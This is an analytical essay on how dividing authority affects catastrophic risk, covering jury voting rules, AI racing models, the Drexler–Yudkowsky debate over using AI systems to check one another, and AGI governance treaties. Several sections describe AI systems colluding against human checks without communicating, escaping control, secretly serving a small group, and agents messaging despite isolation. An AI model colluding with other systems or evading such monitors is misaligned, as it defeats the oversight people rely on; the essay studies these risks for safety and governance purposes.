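Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed in *Convicting the Innocent* that requiring a unanimous verdict can make a jury more likely to convict an innocent person. Under unanimity, a juror's vote changes the outcome only if everyone else votes to convict. A juror who leans towards acquittal should therefore suppose that the other eleven want to convict. Eleven opinions against one would be strong evidence of guilt, so the juror may vote to convict. But if all the jurors reason like this, their votes no longer show what they privately think.

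In the running example, approving a proposal corresponds to convicting. Suppose that harmful and needed proposals are equally common, and that approving a harmful one is as bad as blocking a needed one. Under unanimity, the stable outcome is then for each jurisdiction to veto only about half of the proposals it judges harmful. This is the reverse of the situation where each jurisdiction can act alone, in which rational jurisdictions should act on only about half of their favourable judgments.

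| How five jurisdictions decide | Harmful proposals approved | Needed proposals blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| Unanimity, each votes as it judges | 0.001% | 41% |
| Unanimity, each votes as if decisive | 5.0% | 23% |

When jurisdictions vote strategically, unanimity lets through nearly six times as many harmful proposals as a simple majority. Under unanimity, the share of harmful proposals that pass rises from 1% with two jurisdictions to 7.0% with twelve, and it approaches 8.4% as the number grows.

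The jurisdictions' strategic voting is reasonable, because it prevents many wrong refusals and so reduces the average error rate under unanimity from 20% to 14%. But someone who chose unanimity specifically to prevent wrong acts gets much less protection than the arithmetic implies.

The effect weakens as the stakes rise. If a wrong act does 100 times as much harm as a wrong refusal, strategic voters let through 0.012% of harmful proposals, about twelve times as many as voters who follow their own judgment, but still fewer than under a four-of-five rule. If a wrong act does more than 729 times as much harm as a wrong refusal, a jurisdiction that judges a proposal harmful should veto it even if it expects the other four to approve, because four approvals against one refusal favour a proposal by only 729 to 1. The paradox therefore matters least for the most catastrophic acts, as long as the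 voters agree on how much harm those acts would do.

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested the theory on groups of three and six people in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction against their own evidence, so people evidently take some account of when their vote will matter. But the unanimous groups made fewer wrongful convictions than the majority groups, contrary to the theory.

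### Talking before the vote

Coughlan (2000) replied in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* that real jurors talk before they vote. Suppose the five jurisdictions first hold a straw poll and answer honestly, so that they all know how many of them judged the proposal needed. If they also agree on how bad the two errors are, they want the same decision and can vote together. When the errors are equally bad, all five approve the proposal if at least three judged it needed, so each type of error happens 0.86% of the time. No jurisdiction gains by lying in the poll, because a lie could only lead the group to a worse decision.

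Coughlan also pointed out that a split jury usually leads to a mistrial, not an acquittal. A juror's vote can then also be decisive when everyone else wants to acquit, which gives jurors more reason to vote according to their own judgment.

His reply removes the paradox, but it doesn't bring the risk back down to 0.001%. After an honest straw poll, a rule that formally requires five approvals works like one that requires three or four, depending on how the voters weigh the two kinds of error. If they consider approving a harmful proposal 100 times as bad as rejecting a good one, all five will approve anything that at least four favoured in the poll, and 0.046% of harmful proposals will pass.

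Honesty is also harder to sustain when the jurisdictions want different things. Suppose four of them think a wrong act is 100 times as bad as a wrong refusal, and the fifth thinks it is only five times as bad. The fifth would go ahead with three favourable judgments out of five, but the others insist on four. If the fifth judges a proposal harmful, its report changes the decision only when exactly three of the others favour the proposal. Three favourable judgments are enough for the fifth to want the proposal to pass, so it has a reason to report a favourable judgment that it didn't make. The others may guess this and stop believing its reports.

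### Racing

A jurisdiction in a race may knowingly take a risk because waiting would let a rival win. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice*, where several teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. The teams in this model know exactly how dangerous their choices are, whereas the unilateralist's curse comes from honest mistakes about an act's value.

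Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its caution, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's system is safe equals the winner's caution. An unsafe system is a disaster worth 0 to everyone. A safe system is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e measures the enmity between teams.

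If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', the equilibrium with n teams is

caution = capability ÷ (1 + e × (n − 1)), up to a maximum of 1.

A team with no rivals takes full precautions because it has no one to beat. At any given level of capability, a team takes fewer precautions when it has more rivals or when enmity is greater. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster at maximum enmity (e = 1), where a team considers a rival's safe win no better than a disaster.

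| Teams | Maximum capability of 1 | Maximum of 10, capabilities private | Maximum of 10, capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 83% | 0.5% | 22% |
| 10 | 91% | 9.1% | 38% |

When the maximum skill level is 1, a team can make up for any lack of skill by cutting precautions, and the chance of disaster is very high. Skill matters much more when the maximum is 10. Going from two teams to five then lowers the risk if each team knows only its own skill, because the best of five is more likely to be skilled enough to take full precautions and still compete. With ten teams, the pressure to cut precautions outweighs this benefit.

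When the maximum is 10, the teams are more dangerous if they know more about one another. If capabilities are private, a very capable team takes full precautions because it is probably well ahead. If capabilities are public, the same team cuts its precautions whenever it sees a rival close behind, as it usually does when there are many teams.

Much of this depends on assuming that the winner takes everything, that caution always slows a team down, and that each team chooses its level of caution once, with no regulator and no way to make a binding agreement. Real companies can sell competing products for years, and some precautions make a product better. Teams in the model can also learn about each other's capabilities but can't verify each other's precautions. If they could verify them, they could agree to slow down together, and sharing information might then lower the risk. The percentages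 shouldn't be taken as forecasts, but the model gives a good reason to ask how much each authority gains by acting first.

### Preventing AI systems from colluding

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues that people could safely use very capable AI systems that they don't trust by making the systems check one another. Several systems would propose answers to a question, and others would look for mistakes or deception in the answers. The obvious objection is that the systems might collude against their users.

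Drexler replies that designers control most of the conditions that collusion needs. They can use many systems with different training and opposing tasks, arranged so that a single defector exposes any collusion. They can restrict which systems exchange messages, have each system answer one question at a time with no memory of earlier ones, and withhold information about its wider situation. Many of these choices are good engineering anyway, since varied critics find more mistakes. Drexler accepts that copies of one system may collude, and says designers should sometimes treat several copies as a single source of information.

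Suppose a deception fails if any of ten critics exposes it, and each critic independently has a 20% chance of doing so. The deception survives 11% of the time, and with fifty critics it survives about 0.001% of the time. But if there is a 5% chance that all the critics would join the deception, adding more critics can't reduce its chance of survival below 5%. Since AI systems from different developers already share many errors, it would be rash to assume that their willingness to collude is independent.

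Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, rejected the plan when Drexler restated it in 2022. He expects twenty systems much more intelligent than people to find a way to cooperate if that serves all of them better than betraying one another. They might not need to exchange messages, because each could work out how the others reason, then cooperate with those it expects to cooperate in return. They wouldn't need the same goals either. Two systems that both want to control the world's resources would each rather have an even chance of getting them than be certain that people will switch both systems off. Only systems with exactly opposed goals have nothing to gain from a deal, and Yudkowsky doubted that current training methods could produce such systems.

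Drexler answered that he needs only some arrangement to work, so examples of arrangements that would fail don't refute him. He also thinks Yudkowsky's argument assumes too much about AI systems, because a system can be extremely good at a bounded task without any lasting aim that a plot would serve.

Yudkowsky accepted that designers might keep relatively weak systems from cooperating, but asked how those systems could protect the world from stronger ones built soon afterwards. Drexler would use the weaker systems to design and test defences in advance. Yudkowsky preferred a system that thinks about a single technology and never about minds, because systems that police one another must become good at reasoning about deception.

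The dispute therefore depends on whether very capable systems will have aims that reach beyond their tasks, and whether they can predict one another well enough to coordinate without contact. If both are true, restricting messages won't help much. Drexler makes a good case that varied critics are safer than one system checking its own work, but he doesn't give a probability of collusion that could be used in pⁿ. METR's report of messages between supposedly isolated agents also suggests that his conditions may be harder to maintain than to specify.

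### Sound systems that restrain an errant one

Cooperation between AI systems can also be what protects people. *“Redundant” AI alignment*, a blog post, models a world with n superhuman AI systems, each looking after different people. Each has some chance of going out of control, which averages 5% in the post's main calculations. The others can shut it down if their combined strength exceeds its capability. When M systems work together,

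combined strength = a × (sum of their capabilities) ÷ Mᶜ.

Here c measures how hard it is to collaborate. If c is 0, they cooperate perfectly, and if it is 1 or more, they do no better together than the strongest would alone. The number a is below 1 if escaping is easier than catching. The post's central guess for a is about 0.37, because an errant system can hide its intentions and choose when to act.

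Suppose all the systems have a capability of 1 and c is 0.5. Four sound systems have a combined strength of 0.37 × 4 ÷ 2 = 0.74, which isn't enough to stop the fifth. Stopping it would take eight sound systems, or three if cooperation were perfect.

The post then varies all these numbers over wide ranges. While the systems' capabilities are fairly close, ten systems keep the chance of catastrophe below 15% in 95% of the scenarios, and two hundred keep it below about 1%. But if each improvement multiplies a system's capability, the gap between the strongest and the rest grows over time. When capabilities are widely spread, the chance of catastrophe is still quite likely to exceed 10%, even with two hundred systems. The post concludes that redundancy would be useful at first but could become less effective, perhaps quickly.

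The model assumes that errant systems don't help each other, but Yudkowsky expects them to. It also assumes that capabilities are independent and that developers already know how to make most systems loyal to particular people.

It also conflicts with Drexler's plan in practice. Drexler wants to restrict communication so that the systems can't collude, but sound systems need to communicate to restrain an errant one. If nine sound systems can coordinate over a channel, nine unsound ones could too. Designers might let the systems raise an alarm but not negotiate, but then people would have to be strong enough to act on the alarm.

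### Judging separately before sharing

Jurisdictions usually judge better when they share evidence, as agents did in the model of the unilateralist's curse when they pooled their estimates. But if jurisdictions share their verdicts too early, some of them may stop using their own evidence.

Suppose the five jurisdictions vote aloud, one after another, and the two errors are equally bad. Each weighs the earlier votes along with its own judgment, and follows its own judgment if the evidence is balanced. If the first two approve, the third should approve even if it judges the proposal harmful, because two favourable judgments outweigh its own. The fourth and fifth should do the same, a pattern economists call an information cascade. If the first two misjudge a harmful proposal, all five approve it, so 1% of harmful proposals pass unanimously. If each jurisdiction voted separately on its own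 judgment, only 0.001% would.

One mammography study that Cymek reviews shows a milder version of the same tradeoff. Radiologists who read the images without seeing a colleague's diagnosis found slightly more cancers but also raised slightly more false alarms.

A reasonable compromise is to hold a secret vote before any discussion. Each jurisdiction records its verdict, reasons and sources before it sees anyone else's. A clerk then reveals all the verdicts at once, and the jurisdictions discuss them and vote again. In the Delphi method, which RAND Corporation researchers developed in the 1950s to collect expert forecasts, experts also answer separately, then see one another's responses and revise their own.

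The first votes preserve each jurisdiction's own judgment, and the discussion lets a jurisdiction that has noticed something unusual try to persuade the others. The discussion may also reveal that all five relied on the same laboratory report. Over the years, the first votes show how often the jurisdictions err on the same cases, which the final votes can't show because the discussion has already brought the jurisdictions into agreement.

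Even with secrecy, a jurisdiction may review a file less carefully because it knows that others are reviewing it too. To prevent this, someone has to compare each jurisdiction's first votes with later outcomes and tell it how accurate it was, as in the experiment with individual feedback. Jurisdictions with different aims may still misreport their judgments in the first round.

The rules also have to specify which vote counts. If only the first vote counts, a unanimity rule blocks 41% of needed proposals. If only the last vote counts, a jurisdiction can be talked out of a correct objection, as Morton Thiokol was on the night before the Challenger launch. One option is to let a first-round objection stand until the objector withdraws it and records what new evidence changed its mind. Under this rule, Thiokol's managers might still have given in, but the most senior launch officials would have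 received the engineers' objection.

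## How would one judge a real proposal to divide authority?

A proposal to divide authority usually includes an organisation chart and a voting rule. These aren't enough to tell how much the proposal would reduce catastrophic risk, because the reduction also depends on what the authorities have in common and how they will behave. An assessor can work out the reduction in seven steps.

1. Name the catastrophe and the act that would cause it. "An AI disaster" is too vague to assess, but "a company releases a model that helps someone make a deadly virus" describes an act that somebody could refuse.
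2. Identify the arrangement for that act, whether joint consent, unilateral power or separate domains. Check what happens if the authorities can't agree, since the default may be the dangerous option.
3. Price wrong acts and wrong refusals, and guess how common harmful proposals are. These numbers determine how many consents to require.
4. Trace what the authorities share, such as reports, data, suppliers, software, and anyone able to put pressure on all of them.
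5. Estimate how often a shared fault would mislead them together.
6. Ask how each authority will change its conduct once it knows about the others.
7. Compare the result with the best single authority that the same money and political effort could buy.

It helps to start with the specific act, because the same institution can require joint consent for one act and let a single jurisdiction take another alone. Five agencies cost more than one, so the fair comparison at the end is with a single agency that has all five budgets.

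The number of members may also be a poor guide to how authority is divided. *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, from Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, quotes the legal scholars Posner and Sykes, who classify voting rules by whether states have equal or weighted votes, where the threshold falls between a simple majority and consensus, and whether blocs of similar states must approve separately. If one state holds 52% of the votes, a simple majority rule lets that state decide alone, however many other members there are.

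*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar sequence of steps for AI developers who want to argue that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer defines the system and the decision, lists the unacceptable outcomes, justifies its assumptions about the setting, and splits the system into parts. It then assesses what each part could do alone, and then what they could do together. These steps leave out what is lost by refusing, because the developer only has to show that the risk is below some limit. Someone choosing between voting rules has to weigh that loss as well as the risk.

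### The structural cut

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, a recent preprint by He and Yu, describes a way to trace what approvers share. An assessor lists the possible faults, including one private fault for each approver, and notes which approvers each fault could mislead. The structural cut is the smallest number of these faults that could together mislead enough approvers to authorise an act.

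Suppose that any three of five reviewers can approve a change to a computer system, and that three of them read the same out-of-date monitoring feed. That one fault can mislead all three, so the cut (the smallest number of faults that can get a bad change approved) is one. If every reviewer had a separate source, the cut would be three. It can't exceed the number of approvals required, because that many faults, each misleading a different reviewer, are always enough.

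The Ronin bridge had a cut of one when thieves robbed it, because one company could sign for five of the nine validators and five signatures were enough. Withdrawing the company's leftover permission to sign for one of those five would have raised the cut to two (the company and one other validator). Also raising the threshold to eight signatures would have made the cut five. At Bybit the cut was also one, because a single false display reached every signer.

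Adding voters without raising the threshold can't raise the cut, and it can lower it. Suppose three of five reviewers read the same feed and three approvals are enough to authorise a change. The cut is one, and it stays at one if two more reviewers join, because the feed can still mislead the original three. If only two of the five had read the feed, the cut would have been two, since a wrong approval would have required both the feed and one private fault. Adding a sixth reviewer who also reads the feed would lower it to one. When three reviewers share a feed, an organisation can raise the cut from one to two by requiring four approvals or by giving one of those three a different source.

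He and Yu also prove a lower bound that allows a quick check. The cut is at least the number of required approvals divided by the largest number of approvers that any one fault reaches, rounded up. For example, if a treaty requires eight approvals and no fault reaches more than three governments, the cut is at least three.

The cut depends on which faults the assessor lists. In an example from He and Yu, two reviewers must both approve, and they consult separate data services. The cut is two if the assessor lists only the services, but one if both services draw on the same database and the assessor lists that too. Adding shared faults can only lower the cut or leave it unchanged, so a high cut may just reflect an incomplete list. He and Yu would therefore treat any unknown connection as shared. A cut of one is a more useful finding because it identifies a fault that somebody can fix.

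The cut counts faults but doesn't measure how likely they are, so an arrangement with a cut of one may be safer than one with a cut of two if its single fault is extremely rare. A fault that reaches an approver also won't always mislead them. The cut covers only wrong acts. The same count for wrong refusals is always one under unanimity, because one approver's private fault is enough to block a needed proposal.

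He and Yu have tested the idea only in simulations, where a change passed if two of three simulated models approved it. When all three relied on the same false source, three copies of one model wrongly approved 97.3% of unsafe changes, and three different models approved 96.8%. Three copies with separate sources approved only 6.7%. He and Yu programmed in how faults spread, so these figures are only a check on the arithmetic and aren't evidence about real AI systems. The 6.7% also leaves out any flaw in the model itself, which all three copies would share. The preprint includes 120 tasks for testing real models, but no results from them.

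One simulation suggests that a committee whose members use separate sources can take an easy precaution by treating a split vote as a sign that something may be wrong with the evidence, and investigating before it acts on the majority's view. When one source was false, reviewers with separate sources disagreed about 91% of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time when they all read the false source.

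### Three states and an AI system

Suppose three states must all approve before a company deploys a new AI system. The act is the deployment, and the catastrophe is a harmful system going into use. The states rely on a safety report, which is wrong 5% of the time. When the report is correct, each state independently errs 10% of the time. When it is wrong, every state that relies on it errs.

One state alone then wrongly approves a harmful system with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 14.5%. For three states, the calculation depends on how many separate reports they use:

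- with one report, 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1³ = 5.1%;
- with two, one of which two states share, (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1²) × 0.145 = 0.86%;
- with three, 0.145³ = 0.30%.

The table also includes wrong refusals, on the assumption that the states and reports are as likely to be wrong about a needed system as about a harmful one.

| Who decides | Structural cut | Harmful systems approved | Needed systems blocked |
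|---|---|---|---|
| One state | 1 | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Three states, one report | 1 | 5.1% | 31% |
| Three states, two reports | 2 | 0.86% | 34% |
| Three states, three reports | 3 | 0.30% | 37% |

Adding the second report reduces wrong approvals more than adding two states does. Going from one state to three with the same report cuts wrong approvals to about a third, and adding the second report then cuts them to about a sixth of that. Wrong approvals can't fall below 5% if every state reads only the first report, however many states there are.

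Separate reports also block more needed systems, since each adds another chance of a false alarm. Whether the extra reports are worthwhile depends on β, the loss ratio multiplied by the number of harmful systems for each needed one. Going from one report to three is worthwhile if β is above about 1.4, and three states with three reports do better than one state if β is above about 1.6. For a system that could kill thousands of people, β is probably much higher than both thresholds, unless harmful systems are very rare.

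An overlooked connection between investigators could undo much of the gain. Suppose all three get their test data from one laboratory, and 1% of the time its data are false and mislead all three. A single failure can then cause a wrong approval, where before it took three. Wrong approvals rise from 0.30% to 1.3%, which is higher than with two truly separate reports.

Each state may also review less carefully because it relies on the other two. If each misjudges 25% of harmful systems on a sound report instead of 10%, wrong approvals with three reports rise eightfold to 2.4%. That is still far fewer than one careful state would make. Three careless states would be no safer than one careful state only if each misjudged at least half of harmful systems on a sound report.

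To compare the proposal with the best single authority, suppose that one state commissions all three reports and that a sound report always exposes a false one. This state still wrongly approves 10% of harmful systems because of errors in its own judgment. Three states that each read all three reports would approve only 0.11%, and they would block 27% of needed systems, compared with 37% if each state read only its own private report. Sharing the reports is therefore better if people can tell which report is false. If they can't, a persuasive false report could mislead all three states, and it is safer to keep the reports separate until each state has recorded a first vote.

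### One AI project or several

The choice between one advanced AI project and several is harder because people fear more than one kind of catastrophe. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson ask whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do. Having several projects amounts to unilateral power for some of the dangers they discuss, but is closer to joint consent for another.

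| Catastrophe | What having several projects amounts to |
|---|---|
| An AI system escapes human control | Unilateral power, if one escaped system is enough |
| Thieves or spies steal a dangerous model | Unilateral power, since one theft is enough |
| A small group uses AI to seize control of a country | Closer to joint consent, since other projects could expose or resist it |

Hadshar and Davidson's discussion of loss of control is mostly about racing. A single project would have no Western rival to race, but they think regulation could also slow a race between several companies, and that companies sometimes compete to look safest. The effect on the race with China is unclear. If the United States pooled its computing power, it might gain a longer lead, with more time to pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by pooling its own, and a merged project might be slow and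 bureaucratic.

Critics who answered the note online raised a different objection. Even if nobody races, each project adds another chance that an AI will not do what people want, and a single failure could be fatal. If each of five projects independently has a 5% chance of losing control of its system, there is a 23% chance that at least one will.

The strength of this objection depends on the probability of spread, s, which is how often an escaped system would overcome the other projects' systems. With only one project, no comparable system could stop one that escaped, so the risk equals the project's 5% chance of failure. With five projects, the risk is also 5% when s is about 20%. Five projects are therefore safer than one only if the others could contain an escaped system at least four times in five, or nine times in ten if racing doubles each project's chance of failure. The critics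 doubt that the others could do this, because they think killing or coercing people is easier than protecting them.

Those who favor having several projects reply that one good project might save the rest, for example by finding a reliable way to control advanced AI and sharing it. Catastrophe would then require every project to fail, as under joint consent. The critics reply that companies rarely give valuable secrets to competitors. One defender of several projects accepted that having them could become the worse option once AI can design weapons capable of destroying the world. That seems right to me only if containment is then as hard as the critics expect.

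Shared flaws make both sides' arithmetic less reliable. If all five projects use similar training methods, their failures will tend to coincide. This lowers the chance that at least one project fails, but if one does, the others are less likely to have a sound system that could contain the failure.

Clymer and colleagues give another reason not to rely on 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for AI systems. A developer that catches one system attempting something catastrophic can shut down all the similar ones. Suppose that each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, is caught 9% of the time, and otherwise fails unnoticed. If attempts are independent and the developer shuts down all the systems the first time it catches one, the chance that an attempt succeeds before then is at most 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%, however many attempts there are. Without the shutdown, at least one of a thousand attempts would almost certainly succeed.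 Clymer and colleagues also warn that systems could learn from attempts that nobody noticed. Their example concerns one developer, and the same protection across several companies would require someone with the power to stop all of them.

### Security and the concentration of power

Security is similar. Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to be harder to steal from, because it would have more resources and fewer systems to defend, but also to attract earlier and more serious attacks. A RAND Corporation report, cited in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), found that without government help, companies may be unable to keep determined states from stealing a model. Hadshar and Davidson think the American government could protect several projects well enough. The critics reply that thieves can choose the least protected one. One critic used invented figures of a 50%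 chance of theft from a single project and 33% from each of three. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one among the three is 70%, and each project would have to cut its own risk to 21% to match the single project. However, if the three thefts would all succeed or all fail together, the risk would stay at 33%, and having three projects would be safer.

Hadshar and Davidson worry most about concentration of power. With a single project, fewer outsiders would have the expertise and motive to expose abuses, the rest of the world would have worse access to advanced AI, and the project would be closer to the American government. A small group could more easily make the AI secretly loyal to themselves and use it to take over the country. Rules could require the project to share access and accept oversight, but the project might ignore those rules once it was powerful enough.

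Rival projects protect against a seizure of power only if the same people can't control all of them. If the group attempting it already runs the government, and the government can give orders to every company, that group can control every project, so the structural cut is one however many companies there are. On ties to government, Hadshar and Davidson expect a president to have less attention for each of several projects than for one.

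Their best guess is that a single project is "probably net bad", but they are more confident that the answer is very unclear. The guess rests on a comparison of risks that they hadn't modelled. They put the chance of doom from AI with the wrong aims below 10%, so a reader who thinks it is much higher has reason to lean towards a single project. They also say they could be wrong about whether governments can secure several projects or regulate a race between them.

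They suggest two designs that avoid an all-or-nothing choice. Several companies could build AI but need a central body's approval to train a significantly more capable model. Or a single project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with many companies that adapt and sell them. The first design looks better on the criteria here, because it requires additional consent for the dangerous step of training a more capable model without giving one organization control of all the finished systems. But if the central body wrongly approves a training method that every company uses, all of them could fail together.

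### One project under several governments

Under multilateral control, several governments must consent to a single project's main decisions. There is still only one set of models to guard, and major risks are still taken one at a time. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues for this arrangement, assuming that the first project to build AGI might become so powerful that it was in effect a world government. If one member state then became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. The note recommends fixed voting weights, because a country that could rapidly create digital citizens might otherwise outvote everyone. It also rejects one vote per country, which would give about a hundred small states at least a hundred times as many votes per person as the United States.

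Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns this into a draft treaty. Its model is Intelsat, the organisation that built the global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* explains that member states' votes depended on how much they used the system, and that an American company managed Intelsat for its first 15 years.

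Under the plan, the United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founding members 15% between them. A further 10% would go to countries in good standing, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine that the plan suggests.

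The requirement for six founders to agree matters because without it the United States might be able to take even major decisions alone. Companies can buy up to 23% of the shares but can't vote. If they bought all 23% and the two-thirds rule counted only shares that carry votes, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5%, just over two thirds. The summary of the plan would still require five other founders to agree, but the draft treaty mentions only the two-thirds vote.

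The list of major decisions also omits starting a training run. If the most dangerous moment comes before deployment, when the project first uses a new system internally, the founders' consent may come too late. The draft does require a supermajority for the project's general safety policy, which could cover training if the members include it.

Some of the plan's other safeguards don't depend on votes. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. The leaders of every founding country would also have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If any one of nine leaders could use them alone, and each independently did so by mistake in 1% of years, the project would stop needlessly in 8.6% of years. That may be acceptable if restarting is easy. A larger weakness is that one or more companies would do the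 development. If all nine governments relied on one company's safety report, the structural cut would be one, so they would need their own investigators.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt instead of a joint project. Their draft, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and would require approval and monitoring above 10²². An executive council, initially the United States and China, would govern the agreement.

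If both countries had to agree to any change the council made, either could block a proposal to lift the ban, which would protect against a wrong act, but either could also block a proposal to tighten the limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the operations needed for a given ability to a third each year. If that continued, a run at the limit in three years could do what would take 27 times as many operations today. They would therefore also restrict research, to keep the limit from becoming outdated so quickly.

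Even if each country on the council had a veto, any of them could still act alone unless the others could detect secret training. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors find existing AI chips, track new ones and keep all but small clusters in monitored facilities. Countries outside the agreement could also act alone, and Scher and colleagues estimate that an American and Chinese halt without global enforcement would last only a couple of years before another country caught up.

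They prefer a halt over a joint project because they think nobody, including an international body, yet knows how to make superintelligent AI safe. If they are right, the governments in a joint project would all lack this knowledge, so even their unanimous approval would be weak evidence that a system was safe.
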